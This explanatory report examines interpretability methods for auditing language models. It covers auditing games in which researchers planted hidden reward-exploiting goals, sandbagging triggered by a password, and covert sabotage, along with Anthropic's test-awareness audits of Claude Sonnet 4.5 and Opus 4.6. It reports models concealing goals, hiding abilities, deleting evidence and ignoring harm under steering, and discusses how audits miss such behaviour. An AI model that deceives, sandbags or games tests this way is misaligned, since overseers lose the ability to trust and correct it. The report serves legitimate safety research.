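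The researcher can distinguish between these explanations by setting *A* to 1 while *X* is 0. The network then outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only *B* predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the output correctly in every such case. In this example the researcher knows which experiment to run, but a large network may have backup pathways that operate only in certain contexts, and finding the interventions that reveal them is an unsolved problem. If *A* and *B* were two routes to a harmful action and a developer found and disabled only one, the model would still take the action or, worse, would stop during testing and resume in a context where the other route takes over.

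A model may not use a feature that researchers can find and describe, and assuming that it does is the remaining mistake. The random networks are the clearest example, since they carry information about words through many layers that do not use it. Changing the feature and watching the behaviour is a better test, but it can miss a feature that the model uses. In the example above, removing *A* changes nothing, although *A* is part of the mechanism.

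These mistakes are especially serious when a search finds nothing. Barez and colleagues warn that failing to find something in the components examined does not mean it doesn't exist, and the experiment with artificial features shows why. The rarest features appeared in about one in 300,000 samples, and the SAEs found almost exclusively the most common ones. If a model acted on a hidden aim only in rare circumstances, an SAE might well miss the corresponding feature.

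How reassuring a negative result is depends on how often the method finds dangerous features when they are present. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has such a feature. A search that finds nothing lowers that chance to only 9.2 per cent if the method detects the feature 9 per cent of the time when it is present, but to about 1.1 per cent if it does so 90 per cent of the time. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a report gives only the result of the search.

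### Null hypotheses and stated uncertainty

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. Researchers would specify the behaviour they are explaining, the kinds of explanation they considered, and how they measured the fit. They would repeat the analysis with different data and random seeds, and report how much the explanation changes. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report them all. They would also test the finding against a null hypothesis, a specific account of how it could have arisen without the mechanism they claim to have found.

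A network with random weights is only one possible null, and comparing a trained network with it tests whether training made a difference. Comparing with a partly trained network helps show when in training a mechanism appeared. Probes are usually checked against another null, random labels. For a deception detector, random weights would be much too easy a comparison, because nearly any sign of ordinary competence would distinguish a trained model from a random one. A better comparison is a model that had the same training as the deceptive one, except for whatever caused the deception.

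Random comparisons often take little compute. Twenty are enough to reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold, and some nulls require at most one extra run of the network. SAEs are an exception, because each comparison requires a new SAE. Even for models with at most eight billion parameters, Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one processor for each SAE, so twenty would take about 240 hours.

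The paper argues that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are statistical remedies that the field adopted one at a time. This is its reply to researchers who may feel that statistics is the wrong remedy and that better methods will solve these problems. A benchmark can also reward an artefact, as nearly happened with the question marks in Google DeepMind's data on harmful prompts, so the problem remains for pragmatists, who may say that a tool needs only to work.

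The proposal has limits, which the paper mostly acknowledges. It does not apply to exploratory research, which aims to come up with hypotheses. Researchers can still choose a question that favours their preferred explanation, although they would have to disclose the choice. An explanation that beats a null can still be wrong in other ways, and a second explanation may fit just as well.

### Warranted trust

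Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety. Whether a plausible artefact does harm depends on the people who see it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) offers definitions that help separate good confidence from bad. A person trusts a model to do something specific, called a contract, when they believe the model can fulfil it and accept the risk that it will not. The model is trustworthy if it can in fact fulfil the contract.

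Trust in a model is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted if something else does. Suppose someone trusts a model because its interface looks professional. The model may be good, since a company that can afford designers can often afford good engineers too. But if its predictions became worse and the interface stayed the same, the person would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. An experimenter can therefore measure warranted trust by recording how much people trust a model, making the model better or worse, and recording their trust again. A larger change in trust means that more of it was warranted.

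*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) distinguishes warranted trust from appropriate trust because unwarranted trust can be correct by luck. A release decision also requires justified trust, meaning confidence no greater than a method's measured reliability on relevant cases supports. A person's trust could rise and fall appropriately with a tool's quality and still be too high throughout.

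Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. Extrinsic trust comes from a model's record in tests, as when patients trust a doctor with a history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how the model reasons. It requires that the observer understand the model's true reasoning process and that this process match the observer's idea of good reasoning. Interpretability is meant to provide intrinsic trust, but the experiments on random networks show that the first requirement can fail without the observer noticing, because an explanation can look like good reasoning while describing something the network does not do.

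### Data scientists and misleading explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied how data scientists use interpretability tools, observing 11 people at work and surveying another 197. Each of the 11 received a tutorial, one of two popular tools, and a model that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. One tool used a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, such as age, so that people can inspect the curves. The other, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs.

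The researchers had planted flaws in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which caused a spike in the predictions at 38. Four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Only one noticed that three categories, "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt.", were duplicates. But ten recognised a problem when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work.

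The tools sometimes helped, but their polished charts and public availability also led people to trust them too much. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after noticing something suspicious, and even when the researchers showed them manipulated explanations that made no sense. Trust that barely falls when a tool's explanations become nonsense is mostly unwarranted. More experienced data scientists overtrusted the tools less often.

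These results do not show how often experts misjudge frontier models. The tools and models were much simpler, and interpretability researchers at AI companies have often built their own tools and know their weaknesses. The participants also had nothing at stake, and Jacovi and colleagues argue that an experiment without risk does not measure trust. But the data scientists' job was easier in one respect, because everyone knows what age and working hours mean and they could have checked the charts against common sense. Someone reading a description of an SAE latent has much less to check it against.

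### Checking research by running it

Readers of research papers face a similar problem, because a convincing account may hide faults in the code or data. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a system of AI agents that checks interpretability research by running its code. The agents answer yes-or-no questions about whether the results support the claims, whether the results can be independently reproduced, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model.

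The team tested MechEvalAgent on 30 pieces of research. People had produced ten of them and AI agents the other 20, half of which were attempts to replicate published work and half answers to open-ended questions. Three of the paper's authors also evaluated the research using the same questions, with one person assigned to each piece. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of those and 51 others. If all 138 failures are real, the human evaluators found 63 per cent of them and MechEvalAgent found 86 per cent.

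Some of the 51 may be false alarms. The team ran the system three times and counted a failure if any run reported one. If each run independently flagged 5 per cent of sound items by mistake, about 14 per cent of sound items would be counted as failures. The human evaluators rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5 on average, but they were judging their own system and each saw only one run.

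More than 90 per cent of the projects had at least one failure of reproducibility. Many of these failures were minor, such as missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, and the AI researchers often fixed them a few steps later. Others affected the conclusions. In one project, the AI researcher reported a correlation of 0.66 as evidence for a circuit, but had calculated it from only some of the examples and did not say so in the report. The replication found a stronger correlation of 0.72.

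The full system, which could run the code, agreed with the human evaluators more than 80 per cent of the time. Agreement dropped to about 45 per cent on average when the system could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. This is good evidence that reading a paper is a poor way to check it, at least for an AI reviewer. It is weaker evidence about human experts, because the only human reviewers were three people who had helped design the test, and most of the research they reviewed was done by AI agents.

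Running the code also does not protect against the mistakes in the first half of this section. A probe that detects sentiment in a random network will detect it again when someone reruns the experiment, and probably on new reviews and in other random networks too. It could pass tests of reproducibility and generality without showing what a trained model computes. A reviewer needs the null hypothesis as well as the code. For the most capable models, a reviewer also needs access to internals, which outsiders usually lack.

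Jacovi and colleagues' procedure suggests a more direct test of expert judgement. Interpretability researchers could examine several versions of a large model, judge which ones contain a hidden flaw, and state their confidence in each judgement before learning the answer. Some of them could unknowingly receive results from a deliberately broken tool. If their confidence stayed the same, it would not have come from the quality of the evidence.

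## Auditing games: searching for a goal planted in a model

Auditing games are the nearest thing the field has to such a test. A red team of researchers plants a flaw in a model, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is. The red team then checks the blue team's verdict. The results show whether interpretability helps people reach correct conclusions about a whole model, at least for planted flaws.

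### A model that exploited its graders

Most later games build on one that Sam Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic and described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The planted goal was based on a weakness in how companies train chatbots. A reward model, a second AI system that imitates human judgements, scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A chatbot with information about the reward model's mistakes could exploit them instead of giving good answers.

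The red team invented 52 such mistakes. One was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when the recipe is for an omelette. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented the 52 mistakes as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. They kept the other five as a test, and the model exploited mistakes it had never practised. The 52 behaviours had nothing in common except that reward models supposedly liked them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general goal of getting high scores. They also trained the model not to admit that it had this goal.

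Four blue teams received the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the red team told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to find its cause and any other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams with the data succeeded, and the fourth failed. The successful teams found the few documents about reward models' mistakes, and could then read the list of behaviours or ask the model for it.

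Several simple methods produced clues. When auditors asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10. When they wrote the first words of its answer, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models. Anthropic also found that the model hid its goal less well when writing the user's side of the conversation, because it had learned to hide the goal only as the assistant.

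The fastest success came from an SAE. A single researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors", browsed the active features, and within 90 minutes found one that responded to the crucial documents. Anthropic then found the documents equally well without looking inside the model, by entering the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. The search worked because both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems behaving badly.

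The SAE did better than a search of the training data when the researchers started from the chocolate omelette. A search for similar documents returns only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' mistakes, and the researchers could show that these features caused the model to add chocolate by switching them on and off. A search of the training data cannot provide such causal evidence. However, this is a single example, and the researchers already knew the answer.

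The four teams' results provide little evidence of how much interpretability helped. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) cites the fourth team's failure as evidence that testing behaviour is not enough, since that team had no access to the model's internals. But the team also lacked the training data, which Anthropic considers crucial. With only three successes in four attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19 to 99 per cent. Also, a real model's training data may not contain a handful of documents that explain what is wrong with it.

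### From four teams to 56 models

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can run an AI agent on it afresh as often as they like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the same game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. It had also used this game to develop the agent, so the rates may be too high for other cases. Another agent, which worked only by holding hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven of ten planted behaviours, although a person had to review the many transcripts it flagged.

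Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a larger test with 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or secretly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four ways. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it, and one version in each pair was trained more strongly not to admit to it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 could chat with each of the 56 models and use one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour was right.

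| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with a helper AI writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

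The three best tools were all behavioural. The five white-box tools were SAEs, two kinds of steering vector, the logit lens and activation oracles. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activation into the words the model would predict if it stopped there, and an activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference to the rate on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

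Across all four groups, the gains and losses nearly cancel out. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the loss, because it often made models claim misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. The other four white-box tools together added about three points on average, compared with 16 to 22 for the behavioural tools in rows two to four of the table.

White-box tools did find some things that chatting missed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The agent identified this in one of 16 runs by chatting, eight with an SAE, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two behavioural tools. Another model gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent identify this. Having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 15 of 16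 runs, because the imaginary users kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

In some failures, the tool provided relevant evidence but the agent did not turn it into the right hypothesis. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For example, when the agent investigated a model that cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent might make better use of such evidence, which could improve the white-box results without any change in the tools.

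AuditBench is much better evidence than a single game with four teams, but it tests only part of what a release decision requires. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, so it cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a model without one. The agent also gets ten guesses, which is generous, because a safety team that reported ten possible flaws in a new model, one of which might be real, would still not know whether the model was flawed.

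### Games that include sound models

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a game at the UK AI Security Institute in which false alarms counted against the auditors. A model sandbags when it hides abilities during a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Two of the five models performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

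In the first phase, the blue team had 160 working hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, where guessing would average two or three. It flagged all three sound models, and the only model it considered fit for deployment, Cedar, was sandbagging on every task in the game. One of the sound models, Yew, was a copy of the small Llama model the team used as its trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing. The team put the chance that Yew was sandbagging at 95 per cent, though this figure probably exaggerates its confidence because the rules rewarded bold estimates.

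The probes had been right about Cedar. The blue team had trained them on activations recorded while a model was told to play an honest or a dishonest character, and Cedar, unlike any other model, scored high on many tasks. But the probes also responded to harmless double negatives, and they failed the team's own validation check on Oak, the second sandbagging model. Without a known error rate, the team had no good way to decide which signals to believe, so it gave the probes little weight. Unlike the data scientists whom Kaur and colleagues studied, who trusted their tools too much, this team ignored a correct warning, though its distrust was reasonable given what it knew.

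A much simpler method, training a model on a single correctly worked example, did best. The blue team could train the models in the second phase, and one example was enough to restore Cedar's hidden ability. The team now caught Cedar and cleared one sound model, but it also wrongly stopped suspecting Oak, so only two of its five verdicts were correct. The same training would have raised Oak's score by 35 points on the task where it was sandbagging, but the team ran out of time to try it. The method also produces false alarms, because training on one example sometimes improves a sound model's score. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend it more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

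After the game, the researchers tried SAEs on the two sandbagging models and found suspicious features, including some for programming errors and hedging. However, the most active feature in the unmodified Llama model on the same tests was about refusing unethical requests. A blue team that saw this feature in a model under investigation could easily have taken it for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

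Behavioural auditing did far better in a game where the models made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor using these conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours, without interpretability tools. The agent's summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including statements of intent, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts in which the benign models also behaved oddly.

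### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

Narrow training on one behaviour can leave traces that make that behaviour unusually easy to find. *Diff Mining* (2026) examined how training changes the scores a model gives to possible next words. The words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in another of the 52 invented mistakes. Similarly, if a model has learned to keep a secret word, an auditor can look for concepts that are active in the model but absent from the conversation.

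Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether tools that succeed in auditing games also help with behaviours nobody planted. An AI agent looked for anything unexpected in models' answers to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, the open model Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a random-number function in 26 answers out of 30. The agent traced the error to the names of the function's inputs. When it changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one answer out of 30.

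The researchers then asked a second agent to predict whether a given edit would change a behaviour. The agent could read the conversation and, in some runs, use an activation oracle, an SAE or a natural language autoencoder (NLA), all of which had helped auditors in games with planted flaws. None of these tools improved the agent's predictions on either model tested, and the result was the same for agents from three companies. The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, but hardly ever connected them. The NLA's text stated a causal link in 0.6 per cent of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour.

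This is a serious warning, though it does not directly measure how well the tools detect misalignment. Most of the behaviours were oddities caused by something in the prompt. Planted goals bring concepts into the activations that the prompt does not contain, and a natural hidden goal might do the same. The agents were also limited to reading activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The omelette result depended on switching features on and off, so this comparison excluded the SAE's most convincing use.

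The way researchers plant a flaw also affects how well white-box tools work. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models by seven methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The tools' success still varied greatly between methods. In the most realistic method, the researchers worked the quirk into the data from the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were often harder to interpret than standard model organisms, which suggests that tests on the standard ones overstate how well the tools work.

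Crude training can also hide a flaw by damaging the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from that study and found that the logit lens revealed the quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). They also examined models with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car, one of which had learned to answer only yes or no and gave no reason even when asked. Wang and colleagues want researchers to check that a model organism has the flaw, and also that it has kept its original abilities and writes naturally.

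So planted flaws are not always easier to find than natural ones would be, and no simple correction can convert the success rate for planted flaws into one for natural flaws. Both studies used models with only one or two billion parameters, but AuditBench found a similar spread in a model with 70 billion. The average success rate across tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviours in each.

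### Whether deception has an internal counterpart

*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that calling a model deceptive attributes beliefs and intentions to it, while interpretability describes algorithms, and that nobody knows how the two descriptions are related. In the easiest case for a detector, one internal variable corresponds to one mental state, as the refusal direction roughly corresponds to a decision to refuse. But a chess program that searches through possible moves can be said to know that one move is better than another, even though this knowledge consists in the whole search and is not stored as a separate fact. If deception is like this, there may be no single quantity for a probe to read, even though everything responsible for the deception is inside the network.

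The FAR.AI team is more optimistic. It accepts that a model could learn to answer "no" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned, but argues that a model probably needs a strong representation of both the truth and its own deception to keep its story consistent and deceive people only when it will not be caught. The claim about representing the truth is persuasive, since a liar who loses track of the truth will soon make mistakes. The claim about representing deception is less certain, because a model could combine knowledge of the truth, a prediction of what the user will believe, and a goal without representing "I am deceiving" anywhere.

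*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* recommends studying the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling the user's beliefs and recognising a test, because these may have simpler internal counterparts than deception itself. Finding those counterparts would help, but none of these abilities is evidence of deception by itself, since an honest teacher also models what students believe.

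Model organisms do not settle the question, because it is often unclear whether they deceive in the relevant sense. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from animal research. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent will conclude. A model with a planted trigger may be more like the opossum. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model has reason to think its audience believes and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Cedar may have had only a reflex to perform like a weaker model. On noughts and crosses, the deception probe even tended to give Cedar higher deception scores when it played well than when it blundered.

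Role-play and belief cause similar problems. A model that lies when told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and it kept to this so firmly that they thought it had come to believe it. If so, it was not lying when it said it was Qwen. Researchers can plant a belief by further training, but they still have to check that the model holds it. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check by asking.

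### What a clean audit justifies

Suppose that 10 per cent of models like the one under audit are misaligned. The audit detects 60 per cent of misaligned models, about as many as the best tool in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones, which is optimistic after the sandbagging game. Of 1,000 such models, 100 are misaligned and 40 of those pass. Of the 900 sound models, 855 pass. The chance that a model with a clean audit is misaligned is therefore

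*40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5 per cent*.

The audit has more than halved the risk. But the 60 per cent comes from planted flaws. If the audit detects only 20 per cent of natural misalignment, a little below the average for AuditBench's hardest models, then 80 misaligned models pass and the chance is

*80 / (80 + 855) ≈ 8.6 per cent*.

The audit has now achieved very little. An evaluator who relied on the success rate for planted flaws would estimate the remaining risk at about half its true value. Nobody has enough labelled cases of natural misalignment to know whether 20 per cent is too low or too high.

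Repeating the audit may not help. If a second audit had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, two clean results would reduce the risk from 4.5 per cent to 1.9 per cent. But two audits that use the same tools will probably miss many of the same models, and if they miss exactly the same ones, the second adds nothing. A single audit would have to detect more than 91 per cent of misaligned models to bring the risk below 1 per cent.

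A flag is more useful than a pass. With 60 per cent detection, 60 of the 105 flagged models (57 per cent) are misaligned. With 20 per cent detection, 20 of the 65 flagged models (31 per cent) are misaligned, which is still three times the original risk. A flag also gives investigators a suspected behaviour to try to provoke, which a clean result does not. The AuditBench agent did this when an SAE pointed it towards AI regulation.

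## Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6: interpretability in audits before release

When a company audits a new model before release, no red team has planted a flaw in it, so the findings can't be checked against a known answer. Anthropic describes its audits in system cards, the documents it publishes with its models. In 2025 its researchers used steering vectors to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised the tests. In 2026 they used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to look for things that Claude Opus 4.6 represented internally but did not write down.

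### A perfect score on tests the model recognised

One test of Sonnet 4.5 used 100 honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt a model to do something harmful. In one, the model could delete audit files linking its vendor recommendations to payments it received. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But Sonnet 4.5 also wrote in more than 80 per cent of its answers that the scenario looked like a test.

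The model may have become better behaved, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test. It had also trained on very similar scenarios, so it may have learned little beyond how to respond to this kind of prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, also could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly caused the low rates of deception it measured.

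Discarding the answers that mention a test and scoring the rest works only if the model mentions its suspicion whenever it has one. To look for unstated awareness of testing, Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of Sonnet 4.5 and compared an early version of the model with the finished one. On several misalignment tests, the features whose activity had risen most included ones for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the features could not simply reflect the model's own remarks about testing. A feature for harmful AI characters had become less active, which suggests that the model had also improved in ways unrelated to recognising tests.

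A second method exaggerated the differences between Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4. For every possible next token, the researchers calculated

*amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)*.

If Sonnet 4.5 gives a token a score of 3, Sonnet 4 gives it 2, and α is 1, the amplified score is 4. Text generated with the amplified scores identified the honeypots as tests more often, and often sooner. In one scenario, the amplified model mentioned the test when ordinary Sonnet 4.5 did not. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore have been close to mentioning a test in cases where it did not, but this does not show that recognizing the test affected its behavior.

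### Subtracting a direction for testing

To find out whether recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed it. They tried 14 directions in the model's activations. Ten came from SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts. For one pair, they recorded the activation at the end of "The Assistant is an AI undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" and at the end of "The Assistant is an AI having a conversation with a user". The steering vector is the difference,

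*v = h(testing) − h(conversation)*.

Most of what the two prompts have in common cancels out, which ideally leaves only the idea of being tested. While the model worked on a honeypot, the researchers subtracted a multiple of this vector from its activation at every token:

*h′ = h − αv*.

If the strength α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model writes nonsense. The researchers adjusted α by trial and error to get the largest effect without obvious damage.

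All 14 directions made the model mention testing less often. Some also made it misbehave in up to 8 or 9 per cent of the honeypots. Most of the others made it misbehave in 1 to 5 per cent or had no effect. The researchers repeated the experiment on two further tests, in which the model could sabotage research or commit financial crimes.

| Test | Answers that mention a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with the most effective steering |
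|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The figure of about 8 per cent does not establish how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves when it believes a situation is real. It is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the effect of a typical vector. It also comes from only 100 scenarios, and 8 failures in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 3.5 to 15 per cent. But steering may have removed only part of the model's awareness of being tested, and the rate without any such awareness could be higher.

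Even with the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 did no worse than Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in more than 40 per cent of the research sabotage scenarios. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted to steering much more strongly and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement over older models, and that the rest was independent of it.

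### What the steering vectors removed

Any strong disturbance of a network might make it misbehave. To test this, the researchers also steered against ten random SAE features at the same strength as the chosen ones. The model then mentioned testing somewhat less often but never misbehaved. The researchers also used a classifier to exclude garbled answers. These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation for the SAE results. The random features are a less exact comparison for the vectors made from prompts, whose strengths varied, and a classifier that detects nonsense can miss subtler damage.

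The answers contain signs of such damage. In one honeypot, the model had shared its company's techniques with students and could delete the evidence before an inspection. It refused to do so without steering, but with the testing vector subtracted, it did its routine work and then deleted the files without the reasoning that normally precedes such an action. Anthropic suggests that the model may have started taking every available action without considering the ethics, or that steering had impaired its reasoning.

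Some side effects were less mindless. The researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content in longer conversations, where an AI auditor invented the scenario and responded to the model. In one, the model trained a classifier on data marked "do not use" while writing that this violated the policy. In another, it kept a mine at full production after learning that the waste was poisoning people downstream. In most of the new misbehaviour, the model went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios. The researchers did not see it pursue harmful aims of its own.

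A vector can also contain more than its label suggests. If one of the 14 vectors combined directions for testing and ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model behave worse even if awareness of being tested had no influence. Anthropic could not rule this out, but considered it less likely because the contrasting prompts do not mention good or bad behaviour and the features do not appear to represent ethics. This argument is only partly convincing, because one of the features responds to discussions of AI safety, where testing and good behaviour are closely connected.

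The financial crimes test is better evidence. Sonnet 4.5 rarely mentioned testing in it, and none of the vectors made the model misbehave. A vector that simply weakened the model's ethics would probably have affected its behavior there too, although the scenarios may differ in other ways that matter.

Steering may also have suppressed the model's remarks about testing rather than its recognition of the test. A model that writes "this is a test of whether I will delete evidence" has already named the wrong action, which may be enough to stop it. Anthropic acknowledges that the longer conversations fit this explanation as well as its own. The case of the deleted files suggests that unstated recognition matters too, because the ordinary model had refused without mentioning a test, but one case is not enough to settle the question.

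The researchers also checked whether the SAE features mattered without steering, using 1,000 answers from the early version. Among the answers that did not mention a test, the activity of the four features they had first noticed predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. Natural variation in these features therefore explains only a small part of why the model behaved well in some answers and badly in others.

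A more direct check would use a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training model organisms that act differently during evaluations. If steering makes such a model behave in a test as it does in ordinary use, the vector has worked. Nobody had this comparison for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that even perfectly understanding a model's behaviour in contrived tests would probably not be enough to predict its behaviour in the real world.

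Outsiders disagreed about how much to worry. In a discussion of *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one side argued that evaluation awareness could not be the main reason for the good scores, because some of the tests were identical to situations the model could meet in real use. The other side replied that a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely, when it was very confident, so good behaviour in those tests is weak evidence against scheming. Anthropic found no sign of strategic deception and suspects that recognising a test merely reminds the model of its principles, but it says its experiments are far from airtight. Even if Anthropic's explanation is right, the tests would still underestimate how often the model does damage in real use.

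### How a natural language autoencoder works

By early 2026 the problem had worsened. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where Opus 4.6 recognised a public web-search test and decrypted its answers. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo Research found so much evaluation awareness in early versions of Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

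Unlike steering, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) do not require researchers to decide in advance which concept to look for, and their output is ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how NLAs work and how Anthropic used them in the audit of Opus 4.6.

An NLA involves three copies of the same language model. The first, the target, reads a text and produces an activation *h* at a chosen layer, in this case about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers prompt the second copy, the verbaliser, to describe an activation, and they replace a placeholder in the prompt with *h*. The verbaliser then writes a few short paragraphs, *z*. The third copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the chosen one. It reads *z*, without access to *h* or the original text,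 and estimates the activation as *R(z)*.

Training reduces the average reconstruction error,

*loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²*.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, adjusting its weights to bring its estimate closer to the true activation. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to write descriptions that lead to a small reconstruction error. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from normal language.

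A verbaliser that starts as a plain copy of the target produces nonsense because it has never been trained on activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it passages of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser's first descriptions imitated these guesses, which Opus 4.5 made without access to any activations. The team acknowledges that this introduces unknown biases.

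The team reports reconstruction quality as the share of variance explained,

*1 − (average reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of h from the mean activation)*.

A score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation, and 1 is perfect. The NLAs scored about 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries, and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. Their descriptions also became more informative, for example by better revealing facts about a user that the text only implied. The improvement was sometimes small. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83 to 86 per cent.

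### Why good reconstruction does not guarantee a true description

The loss rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true, so the verbaliser and reconstructor could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalisers produced increasingly garbled text while their reconstruction scores rose. To check the final NLAs for such a code, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

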